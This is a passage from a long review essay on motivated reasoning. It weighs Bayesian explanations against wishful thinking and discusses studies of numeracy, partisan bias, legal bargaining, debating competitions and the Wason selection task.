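If the believer and the doubter then read a second study of the same kind, whose result is that X is true, the two results cancel, and the believer goes back to 80% and the doubter to 20%. The believer now gives the study supporting X a 55% chance of being reliable and the study against X a 26% chance, and the doubter gives them the reverse. So prior beliefs alone can produce ratings like the students', but in this example they do not produce polarization.

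Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris (2014) raised this kind of objection to research on motivated reasoning in general. In statistics, a method is biased if its answers miss the truth in a consistent direction. Hahn and Harris compared this strict sense with the looser ones common in psychology, and argued that researchers need to work out what an unbiased person would have concluded before they call anyone biased. Lord and colleagues had no such standard, so they could show that the two groups differed but not that either had made an error.

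Polarization is harder to explain without wishes, but not impossible. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed that two rational people with opposite beliefs should sometimes both become more confident in those beliefs after seeing the same data, depending on what else they believe about how the data arose. For example, a politician might assert X to a believer who is 80% confident in X and a doubter who is 20% confident. The believer thinks she is right about such things 80% of the time. The doubter thinks she is right only 20% of the time, because she is paid by an industry that profits when people get them wrong. After hearing her, the believer should be 94% confident in X and the doubter 6%.

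Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that an unbiased evaluation of the evidence could explain even the results of the death penalty experiment. That is possible, but only if the students held certain other beliefs, for example about deterrence research, and Lord and colleagues did not ask about any such beliefs.

### When the two cannot be separated

Political scientists have had to take this objection seriously because much of their evidence comes from partisans. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reviewed research on why Republicans in the United States are less likely than Democrats to think that people are changing the climate. A common explanation is that Republicans reject the science because they dislike its conclusion. Druckman and McGrath reply that the evidence is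 equally consistent with people wanting the truth but trusting different sources. They call this the observational equivalence problem.

Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment in which Zhou showed Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support for action, and three reduced it. This could be motivated reasoning, if the Republicans responded by thinking up counterarguments. They may instead have taken a message to be aimed at Democrats and inferred that the policy was bad for people like themselves. Druckman and McGrath also point out that a wish for accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. In a study by van der Linden, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change.

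The distinction matters in practice. If people distrust climate scientists, it makes sense to look for a messenger they trust, but a new messenger may not help much if they dislike the conclusion itself.

Druckman and McGrath think there is a difference in principle. On their account, someone who wants to be accurate may judge a study by its source or method, but her judgement does not depend on her prior belief about the question the study addresses. This test is too strict, because the believer in the example above judged the study by that prior belief and had no wish about the answer. Some philosophers and psychologists would still call this a mistake. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a view of rationality on which people should judge a study's rigour without regard to whether its result suits them. But anyone who accepts Bayes' rule as the standard has to allow the believer's reasoning.

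Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, compared people's political beliefs after new information with those that an unbiased Bayesian would hold. In a separate article that year, they criticised the two most common kinds of experiment on political reasoning. In one, experimenters randomly vary the conclusion of an otherwise identical study. In the other, they randomly vary which party endorses the same policy. Switching the conclusion changes both whether a reader likes the result and whether it fits what she already thought, so randomisation cannot separate the two effects.

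The political scientist Andrew Little gave the objection its most general form. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, showed that, for a natural model of how wishes affect belief, every wishful person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no wishes who would hold identical beliefs whatever evidence the two of them saw. The idea is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum of logarithms, and we can add a term $w$ for the pull of a wish:

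$$\log\text{odds}(X\mid D)=\log\text{odds}(X)+\log\frac{P(D\mid X)}{P(D\mid \text{not }X)}+w$$

Suppose a man's evidence supports odds of 1 to 1, but his wish multiplies them by 4, so he believes X at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. He will react to every new study exactly as the believer does, whose 80% rests entirely on evidence. The study against X also lowers his belief to 63%. The prior term $\log\text{odds}(X)$ and the wish term $w$ always appear together, so nobody can separate them by watching how he responds to evidence. Little concluded that comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to information has no value for detecting motivated reasoning.

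The equivalence also limits what the critics can claim. If nobody can tell the man from the believer, a Bayesian account of his behaviour is no evidence that he lacks a wish. His starting 80% may itself come from years of choosing which newspapers to trust. Bayes' rule governs how beliefs should change, so a person can apply it perfectly to beliefs she had no good reason to hold.

### Measuring or changing the wish directly

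One approach is to measure wishes and prior beliefs separately. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some of them without knowing its result. Both prior beliefs and preferences contributed to biased judgements. This is some of the more direct evidence that wishes matter. But a person may think a policy effective because she wants it to be, or want it because she thinks it effective, and two survey questions can't show which.

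Jettinghoff looked instead at weak evidence. A Bayesian can easily justify being suspicious of a good study that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence, but people in Jettinghoff's first four studies were also willing to count an anecdote, or the opinion of one person with no expertise, as evidence when it favoured a belief they preferred. He takes this as a challenge to the Bayesian account. It does challenge the version in which people are merely cautious about surprises, but the example of the believer and the doubter shows how a Bayesian can explain it. If the study had come out in favour of X, the believer would have raised her estimate of the chance that it was reliable from 50% to 60%, simply because it gave the answer she expected.

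Researchers can also try to change people's goals. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which Bolsen and others gave people facts about a 2007 US energy law and told some of them that Democrats had endorsed it and others that Republicans had. Some participants had to justify their party affiliation, some had to justify their position on the law, and some had to do neither. Those who had to justify their position ignored the endorsements and relied on the facts. The other participants supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did.

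Random assignment should have made the groups' prior beliefs about the same, so those beliefs alone can't easily explain the difference. But people who expect to defend a position may just read the facts more closely. Druckman and McGrath also note that people who have just justified their loyalty to a party may give answers that support the party without believing them.

### News that carries no information

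Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to stop prior beliefs from affecting the result. He recruited about 1,000 Americans online and asked them questions with numerical answers. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million Americans, and asked for the rate in 2016. Thaler expected Republicans to want the answer to be high and Democrats to want it to be low. Participants had to give their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below, and could earn more by giving it honestly.

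Each person then got a message saying the answer was greater or less than her own guess. The message came from either True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which never did. She didn't know which source had sent it and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from this message. She has already said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so if the source is True News, she expects the message "greater" with probability one half. If the source is Fake News, it sends "greater" when the answer is lower, which also has probability one half. Similarly, in the example of the two readers, a reader who gives X exactly 50% expects a reliable study to come out against X with probability $0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.9=0.5$. This is the same as for a coin flip, so she has no reason to change her view of the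 study. Thaler in effect chose, for each person and each question, a claim that the person thought had an even chance of being true.

People nevertheless rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that didn't. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, which included racial discrimination, gun laws and climate change. On three neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people's trust fell between the two, so they seem to have trusted agreeable messages more and disagreeable ones less. The gap was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler also found the effect for news about people's own scores, and confirmed his main results a year later with new participants and preregistered hypotheses.

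The messages also changed people's beliefs about the questions themselves. When Thaler let half of the participants revise their guesses, they moved away from the average guess more often than towards it, so uninformative news was enough to push people further apart. Participants also trusted Fake News 6.0 points more than True News on the political topics. Thaler's explanation is that past motivated reasoning had already pushed their guesses in the direction they liked, and a false message pushes a person further in the direction of her error.

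This result only partly avoids Little's equivalence. If a wish had shifted someone's beliefs only before she read the message, her median would already reflect the shift, and she would have no reason to trust one message more than the other. Thaler's 9 points measure the additional effect of wishes when people read the message. They exclude any effect wishes had on the earlier guesses, so the total effect on these beliefs could be larger.

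The 9 points are a moderate effect. If the two averages lay evenly around 50%, they would be 54.5% and 45.5%. A Bayesian would move from 50% to either figure on a hint only 1.2 times as likely to come from one source as from the other. Each study in the example of the two readers was much stronger evidence, since it shifted the odds by a factor of 7 to 3, enough to move a reader who began at 50% by 20 points. Thaler's participants also had only their wishes to guide them, and a wish may count for less when someone has real evidence to consider.

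### Good and bad news about oneself

Economists had earlier tried to settle the matter by giving people news and telling them exactly how reliable it was. Suppose a woman thinks she has an even chance of having scored in the top half on a quiz. The experimenter gives her a message about her score and tells her that such messages are right three times out of four. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her estimate to 75% after good news and lower it to 25% after bad news. If she raises it to 75% but lowers it only to 35%, she has treated good and bad news unequally, and doubts about the source can't explain it.

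These experiments have given mixed results. Eil and Rao (2011) studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and looks, and Möbius and colleagues (2022) studied beliefs about scores on an intelligence test. Both found that people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Thaler lists one more study that agrees with them and five that found no good evidence of such a difference. One of the five, Coutts (2018), found that people handled good and bad news about themselves much as they handled news on neutral matters.

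Thaler thinks this kind of experiment is not sensitive enough. People given partly reliable news usually change their minds much less than Bayes' rule requires, whether the news is good or bad. If the woman moves only 12 points when she should move 25, a wish that adds or subtracts a point or two is hard to detect. He has also found that men tend to reason their way to a higher opinion of their own performance, while women on average follow Bayes' rule, so results could depend on who took part. But the five studies may have found no difference because the effect of wishes was very small.

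There is a similar dispute about optimism. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as cancer, told them how common each one was, and asked them to estimate again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected. Critics including Shah and others (2016) replied that the pattern could be a statistical artefact, and Garrett and Sharot (2017) defended the finding.

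People can respond more to good news than to bad even when no wish is involved. Suppose a man thinks that 20% of people get some illness, and knows that his family history doubles his odds. He should put his own risk at 33%. If he learns that the true share is 10%, he should lower his estimate to 18%, a fall of 15 points. If he learns that it is 30%, he should raise his estimate to 46%, a rise of 13 points. He was wrong about the share by 10 points in both cases, but his response to the good news is larger. For a man whose habits halve his odds, the response to the bad news would be larger. So researchers cannot tell from the size of these changes whether people are optimists unless they also know what each person had reason to think about his own risk.

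### Changing the order of the information

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, whose reliability nobody knows. They used the fact that a Bayesian ends up with the same beliefs whatever order she learns things in. In the sum of logarithms above, each new piece of evidence adds a term, and the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. This is true even if one piece of evidence changes how she interprets another, because by the end she knows both.

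Someone with a wish may instead be affected by the order in which she learns things. If she learns that her party backs a proposal and then reads an argument against it, she may hardly take the argument in. If she reads the argument first, she has no reason yet to ignore it, and she may not go back later to discount it.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six proposals that US states had put to a vote, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposal, so the researchers could truthfully present any of them as a Democratic or a Republican cause. Participants saw the endorsements and a short argument for or against the proposal, in random order. Before and after seeing these, they gave the probability that they would vote for it.

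The participants showed the patterns that researchers have often taken for motivated reasoning. On a 100-point scale, they rated arguments about 10 points higher when the arguments agreed with their prior belief, and an endorsement from their own party affected their vote more than twice as much as a favourable argument. But the endorsement did not have a larger effect when it came first. Little and Nunnari point out that people could produce all the familiar patterns without any motivated reasoning if they sincerely think that they and their party tend to back better policies.

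The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Everyone read the same mix of four pieces of information, but some knew beforehand which side they would argue, and others found out only afterwards. Among those who found out afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 points.

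The extra 5 points or so are good evidence that a goal changed how people took in information, because a random assignment gives no information about whether the proposal is good and cannot depend on prior beliefs. The 7 points are harder to interpret, since people may have persuaded themselves while writing or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Little and Nunnari suspect that wishes distort thinking mostly when people are arguing, and that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to this than ordinary voters.

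Their result for the first study does not necessarily conflict with Thaler's. He chose questions on which the parties have long disagreed, while they had to choose proposals that did not divide the parties, and people may not care much whether their party is right about ranked-choice voting. Their method also cannot detect a wish that affects someone's prior belief but not how she handles later information, because such a wish would produce no effect of order. Little and Nunnari argue that this kind of wish does less harm in the long run, because people who differ only in their prior beliefs will come to agree if they see enough evidence.

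### Where wishes leave the clearest mark

Evidence that wishes affect what people look up, remember and calculate is more consistent than evidence that they affect how people weigh the news they receive. Thaler notes that economists have repeatedly found people avoiding information that might be unwelcome, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they decline the genetic test. Little and Nunnari cite several studies in which people remembered pleasant facts about themselves, such as good results on an intelligence test, better than unpleasant ones. Some of this may be guessing, since someone who has forgotten her result may reasonably guess that it was good. Little and Nunnari also cite an experiment by Exley and Kessler (2024), in which people made mistakes in simple addition when the wrong total let them believe something more pleasant. It is hard to think of a prior belief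 that would justify such mistakes.

Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Sommer and others (2024) that would explain this pattern of evidence. Sommer and others suggest that people have some control over which evidence they look for and how they examine it, but that once they have judged it, their wishes cannot affect how they revise their beliefs. If that is right, $u$ affects $p$ only indirectly, through how a person gathers and examines evidence, and her beliefs could be badly slanted even though she follows Bayes' rule at every step.

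## Are more able reasoners less swayed by what they want to believe?

Sommer and others suggest that wishes act mainly on how people gather and examine evidence. People who are good at examining evidence may correct their mistakes, including the ones that wishes cause. Human reasoning would then come closer to neutrality of belief as it improved, and only weak reasoners would have badly slanted beliefs. But Kunda thought that people give up a conclusion they like when they cannot build a convincing case for it. An abler person can build more cases, so she might keep beliefs that someone else would have to drop, without being any better at judging the facts.

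Psychologists sometimes claim that ability makes bias worse, and sometimes only that it does not reduce bias. A study in which more and less able people are equally biased is evidence against the first claim and for the second.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability makes bias worse comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), a study of why the public stays divided over factual questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. One common explanation is that people understand too little science and think too hastily, in which case the best reasoners should be the least divided. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought instead that people protect their standing in the groups they belong to, and that good reasoners are better at doing so.

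In 2013 the researchers tested the numeracy of 1,111 US adults, meaning their skill with numbers and their habit of using them carefully. Most people found the nine questions hard, and the average score was 3.7. Everyone then read about an invented study, saw its results in a table, and chose between two conclusions. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a later paper on the same kind of problem, gives an example:

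| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned guns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban (75 out of 298) and in only 16% of the others (21 out of 128), so the table favours the ban. The reader has to compare proportions because there are many more cities in the top row. Most people instead compare the 223 with the number beside it or the number below it, and both comparisons make the ban seem to have made crime worse.

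Some of Kahan's participants saw a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, while others saw the same numbers presented as results from a trial of a skin rash cream. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Each person saw only one version, and a quick reading always led to the wrong conclusion.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong conclusion. When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people did better, and three quarters of those in the top tenth for numeracy got it right. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did equally well. When the data were about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and people's answers depended on their politics. Partisans who had answered three numeracy questions correctly were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right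 answer when it suited their side than when it did not. For those who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points.

The more numerate partisans did at least as well as the others on every version. When the right answer suited them, they led by 21 points among conservative Republicans and 32 among liberal Democrats. When it did not, they led by only 3 and 11 points, which is within the margin of error. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people work out the proportions only when they dislike the quick reading. Ditto and Lopez's students had treated their saliva tests in much the same way. Less numerate people may dislike the quick reading just as much but are less able to find out what is wrong with it.

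The philosophical critique *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines how this effect is supposed to arise. Suppose 80% of people check the table when they dislike the conclusion a quick reading suggests, and only 20% do when they like it. Suppose also that less numerate people who check find the right answer 40% of the time, that more numerate people who check find it 80% of the time, and that anyone who doesn't check gets it wrong.

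| Share who find the right answer | When it suits them | When it does not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 32% | 8% | 24 points |
| More numerate | 64% | 16% | 48 points |

These gaps are close to Kahan's, even though both groups in the example are equally selective about when they check. If his gaps arose the same way, they would show that selective checking makes more difference to people who are good at checking, not that able people are more partisan or have stronger wishes. The selectivity also need not come from a wish, since anyone has more reason to recheck a result that contradicts her prior belief. There is a hint of this in the experiment, where people of average politics were 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected such bans not to work.

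"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" does not treat numerate partisans as irrational. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but an opinion his friends reject can lose him their trust. He may therefore be better off believing what they believe, although everyone is worse off if everyone does this. On this account, his ability serves his goal of keeping their trust very well but makes his beliefs less accurate.

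### Attempts to repeat the result

The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favoured their own side when they read such tables, but did not find that numeracy widened the gap. A guest post on Kahan's blog at the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether this was a convincing replication, and used the paper as an example of how replication can go wrong. In emails published on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), Ballarini and Sloman agreed that they should not have used the word "replication". Ballarini put the null result down to differences between the studies, but Sloman said the work still left him with less faith in the general rule.

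*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) then repeated the experiment with an analysis plan registered in advance. Three members of the team later wrote that the replication had failed to find the effect of numeracy, while researchers who ran a larger test in 2023 counted its result as mixed.

In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans gave much the same answers on every topic. Because there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen, this result is better evidence about those topics than about the effect of ability.

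The most thorough test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan and Peters had argued that replications might fail if their samples did not represent ordinary Americans, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel recruited at random from the US population, and one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as the original study, and registered their plans in advance. Each participant gave a view on one of five topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation), answered nine numeracy questions, and read a table with the numbers from the original study.

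People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also right more often, but numeracy helped about as much when the answer was unwelcome (a slope of 0.110) as when it was welcome (0.111), so the partisan gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. On gun control, the topic Kahan originally studied, the results leaned the opposite way from his. The gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. Only about 470 people saw that topic, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence that numeracy reduces bias, but it is much harder to reconcile with the claim that numeracy nearly doubles bias.

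In my arithmetic above, ability always widens the gap, so something in it must be wrong for these people. The more numerate may have checked the table whether or not they liked the quick reading. Or people who could not make sense of the table may have fallen back on their party's answer, which would create a gap among the less numerate too. A conference poster by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, fits the second explanation. Participants' conclusions followed their ideology at first, but much less once the researchers simplified the problem.

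Stagnaro and colleagues also reviewed earlier attempts to find Kahan's effect. One independent team had found it, in a study of Australians and climate change. Six had failed, including Ballarini and Sloman, and three had mixed results. In one of the failures, Lind and others gave Swedes a table about refugees and crime, and the more numerate were less biased. These teams used different topics, countries and designs, so counting successes and failures is only a crude way to judge the evidence. But together with the 2023 study, the count gives little support to motivated numeracy as a general rule.

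### Reflection and self-control

Numeracy is only one kind of ability, and it especially helps with reading tables. Researchers have also studied cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an answer that comes to mind quickly. A typical test question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people think at once of 10p, but the answer is 5p. In a 2013 study, Kahan found that people who scored well on such questions were more inclined than others to credit evidence that suited their politics, even when the evidence contained no numbers.

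Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, tested this idea again, this time in the UK. Their 504 participants rated 4,963 news messages, about ten each. The researchers also measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. The record of their data, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), lists the measure as a Go/No-Go task, in which a person responds quickly to one signal and does nothing when another appears.

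People favoured messages they agreed with on both political and non-political topics. Neither cognitive reflection nor inhibitory control had more than a small association with this bias. On political topics, higher cognitive reflection was more likely to go with less bias than with more, whereas Kahan's account predicts the opposite. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive. With 504 people, the study could easily have missed a weak association, but a strong tendency for reflective people to be more partisan would probably have shown up.

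Studies of fake news mostly agree. The survey *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports that Pennycook and Rand found analytical thinkers better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suit their party. In a study of 1,973 participants, Ross and others found no significant link between analytic thinking and a greater willingness to share messages that suited one's own side. Calvillo and Smelter reached the opposite conclusion from Pennycook and Rand.

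Kahan and colleagues also relied on surveys in which the people who know most about science are the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. Ability may not be the reason, because people who know a lot of science probably also follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know what their party thinks and to have heard its arguments. They could end up further apart because they have different information and trust different sources, even if they reason as fairly as anyone else.

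### Able people and their own side

Myside bias is the tendency to find and favour reasons for what one already believes. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found in several studies that it has little or no relation to intelligence. In one, they told some American students that a German car was unusually dangerous to people in other cars and asked whether the United States should ban it. They asked others whether Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. The students were much more willing to ban the German car, and those with higher scores on the SAT, the US college entrance test, were about as biased as the rest. This is surprising because more intelligent people do better at many other reasoning problems.

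Toplak and Stanovich (2003) found a possible reason why intelligence predicts myside bias poorly. They had students give arguments for and against their own views on three issues. Students gave more arguments for their own side on each issue, but those who were very one-sided on one issue were not especially one-sided on the others. If myside bias depends more on the issue than on the person, it is not a stable trait that intelligence could predict well.

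There is fair evidence that ability fails to reduce bias, although this claim isn't settled either. Stanovich and West's studies support it, as does the constant 9-point gap in the 2023 study. Prior belief doesn't fully explain that gap, which was still 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what people already thought about the topic. The Swedish study and the small lean in the British one are evidence against the claim. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* gives a result that depends on what one counts as bias. People judged two fictitious studies, and the more numerate were less likely to treat the two unequally. But the researchers could not tell whether numeracy weakened the link between people's attitudes and which study they favoured.

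Ability can also make people's beliefs more accurate without making them more neutral. Suppose a less numerate person reads such tables correctly 45% of the time when the answer suits her and 35% when it does not, while a more numerate person does so 65% and 55% of the time. Both are 10 points more accurate when the answer suits them, so neither is neutral, but the more numerate person reads unwelcome results correctly more often than the other reads welcome ones.

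Kahan and colleagues doubted that science education would do much to end disputes like the one over guns, because they thought partisans would use their better reasoning only when it helped their side. If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, numerate people also apply their skill to evidence they dislike. This doesn't show that teaching numeracy would have the same effect, because all these researchers compared people who already differed in ability, and such people differ in other ways too.

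## Do people reason equally well for whatever side they are given?

Researchers can assign goals at random, which they cannot do with numeracy. If a coin toss decides which side of a case someone will argue, a later difference in belief between the two sides must come from the goal or from what people did to pursue it. This avoids the problem that Little described.

People are often given goals at work in much the same way. A lawyer argues for whichever client hires her, and law schools teach that she can do this while privately judging his case fairly.

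### A side in a lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had read the same pages. They guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would think was a fair settlement. They then had half an hour to agree on a sum. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them $5,000 in pretend legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

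Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, while the others learned them only after they had read it and written down their guesses of the judge's award. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compares the results of such experiments, reports that learning the roles early widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500, most of what the judge actually awarded. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

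Both groups knew their roles by the time they bargained, so bargaining hard for their own side can't explain why one group settled less often. The groups differed in whether they had a side while reading. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the design is based on the idea that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they have already made. Little and Nunnari found the same thing with ballot proposals.

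*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and in a Bayesian analysis of the new data, no effect on settlement was more probable than an effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful. The effect on people's guesses replicated better, at about half its original size.

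In an earlier experiment on wage bargaining, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that the more self-serving the two sides' ideas of a fair wage were, the longer they stayed on strike. Background information about the dispute made those ideas more self-serving. This suggests that having all the facts may not bring people to agree, which fits Kunda's account, since more information gives each side more to choose from.

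People in these experiments could see the other side's case if someone made them look for it. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students and counted their bargaining results towards their grades. After reading the file, half of the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
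|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Among the pairs who made lists, the motorcyclist's guess was about as likely to be below the driver's as above it. The instructions also warned motorcyclists that judges often award less than they expect, and drivers that judges often award more, and that advice alone may have moved some guesses. But Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, had already tried simply telling people about the bias, and it changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. They expected their opponent to be biased and thought themselves immune.

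### How quickly people persuade themselves

People start to believe in a side soon after they are given it. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a classroom argument and asked them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes, their predictions clearly favoured the side they had been given. Spamann also reminded some of them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy, but this made no difference.

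*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people and reaches a stronger conclusion. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone changed what they believed about that person's character and guilt and about how severe the punishment should be. It also changed beliefs that are normally very stable. The bias appeared even when people could earn money for holding true beliefs, and even among professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it. Melnikoff and Strohminger call the influence automatic, meaning that advocates cannot control it. The experiments are good evidence that wanting to be fair, or having been taught to be, is not enough to prevent the bias. Other methods might still work, because the business students who wrote down the weaknesses in their own case largely got rid of a similar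 bias.

Most people who argue an assigned side in laboratory studies are beginners with little at stake. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore went to four international debating competitions, where 473 debaters from 58 countries argued 19 motions on subjects such as free movement in the European Union and investment in geoengineering. Debaters like these practise arguing either side for years. The competitions assign them a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare without doing research.

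The researchers surveyed the debaters just before each debate and again just after it, before the judges announced a result. They asked how likely it was that various statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. In the debate on free movement, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. They also asked how likely the side proposing the motion was to win most of the debates on it taking place in other rooms. Debaters could win money for accurate answers to both kinds of question.

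| Gap in percentage points | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that help the proposing side, by assigned side | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Chance that the proposing side wins elsewhere, by assigned side | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Facts that help the proposing side, by own politics | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Before the competitions began, the two sides had the same beliefs about such facts. Fifteen minutes of preparation created a wider gap between them than the one between debaters whose politics fitted the motion and those whose politics did not. The debaters were mostly young and fairly liberal, so their politics divided them less than politics divides the public. The gap between the two sides was also modest. If they moved equally far, each moved about three and a half points. Relative to the spread of people's answers, the average effect was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies.

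After the debate, debaters could name more arguments for the other side (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the gap between the assigned sides in beliefs about the facts shrank by too little to distinguish from chance. The rise in the second row is mostly an artefact, because only the online competitions asked that question afterwards, and the gap there was already 6.9 points before the debate. Disagreement that came from the debaters' own politics did fall. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this is because many people had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics, while the debate kept reinforcing their assigned side.

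At the online competitions, the researchers asked the factual questions again on the second day. The effect was still 80% as large as straight after the debates, although the debaters had argued about at least one other subject since. Nobody surveyed them after the competitions, so it isn't known whether the beliefs lasted weeks or faded within a few days.

Experience helped a little. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the others, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances in other rooms. Experienced people were also aware of the problem. Adjudicators at the online competitions predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, when the true gap was 7.8, and their prediction for the gap in confidence was within a point of the true figure.

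Part of the explanation is that people search for arguments mainly on one side and then forget to allow for it. Suppose there are three good arguments on each side of a motion, and a debater preparing to propose it thinks of all three in favour and one against. If he takes his list at face value, the case for the motion looks three times as strong as the case against. He has no false beliefs about any of the arguments, but he should allow for having looked mostly on one side. Schwardmann and colleagues found evidence that debaters put more effort into arguments for their own side and that this accounts for some of the shift in their beliefs.

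### A logic puzzle with a wanted answer

Two people can disagree about a lawsuit or a policy without either having made a mistake, because such questions involve a lot of judgement. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that has a definite right answer. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The person must turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

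- **E** has to be turned over, because an odd number on the back would break the rule.
- **K** can stay, since the rule makes no claim about consonants.
- **4** can stay as well. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, but so would a consonant.
- **7** has to be turned over, because a vowel on the back would break the rule.

Only about one person in five gets this right when working alone. Most people pick E, but many add the 4, which cannot show that the rule is false, and leave out the 7, which can. Wason thought they were looking for cards that would confirm the rule. Offering money for the right answer does little to improve performance.

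Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, reasoned that people look for exceptions when they want a claim to be false. People ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, and some supporting evidence is nearly always available. With an unwelcome claim, they ask whether they must believe it, which should make them want to turn over the 7.

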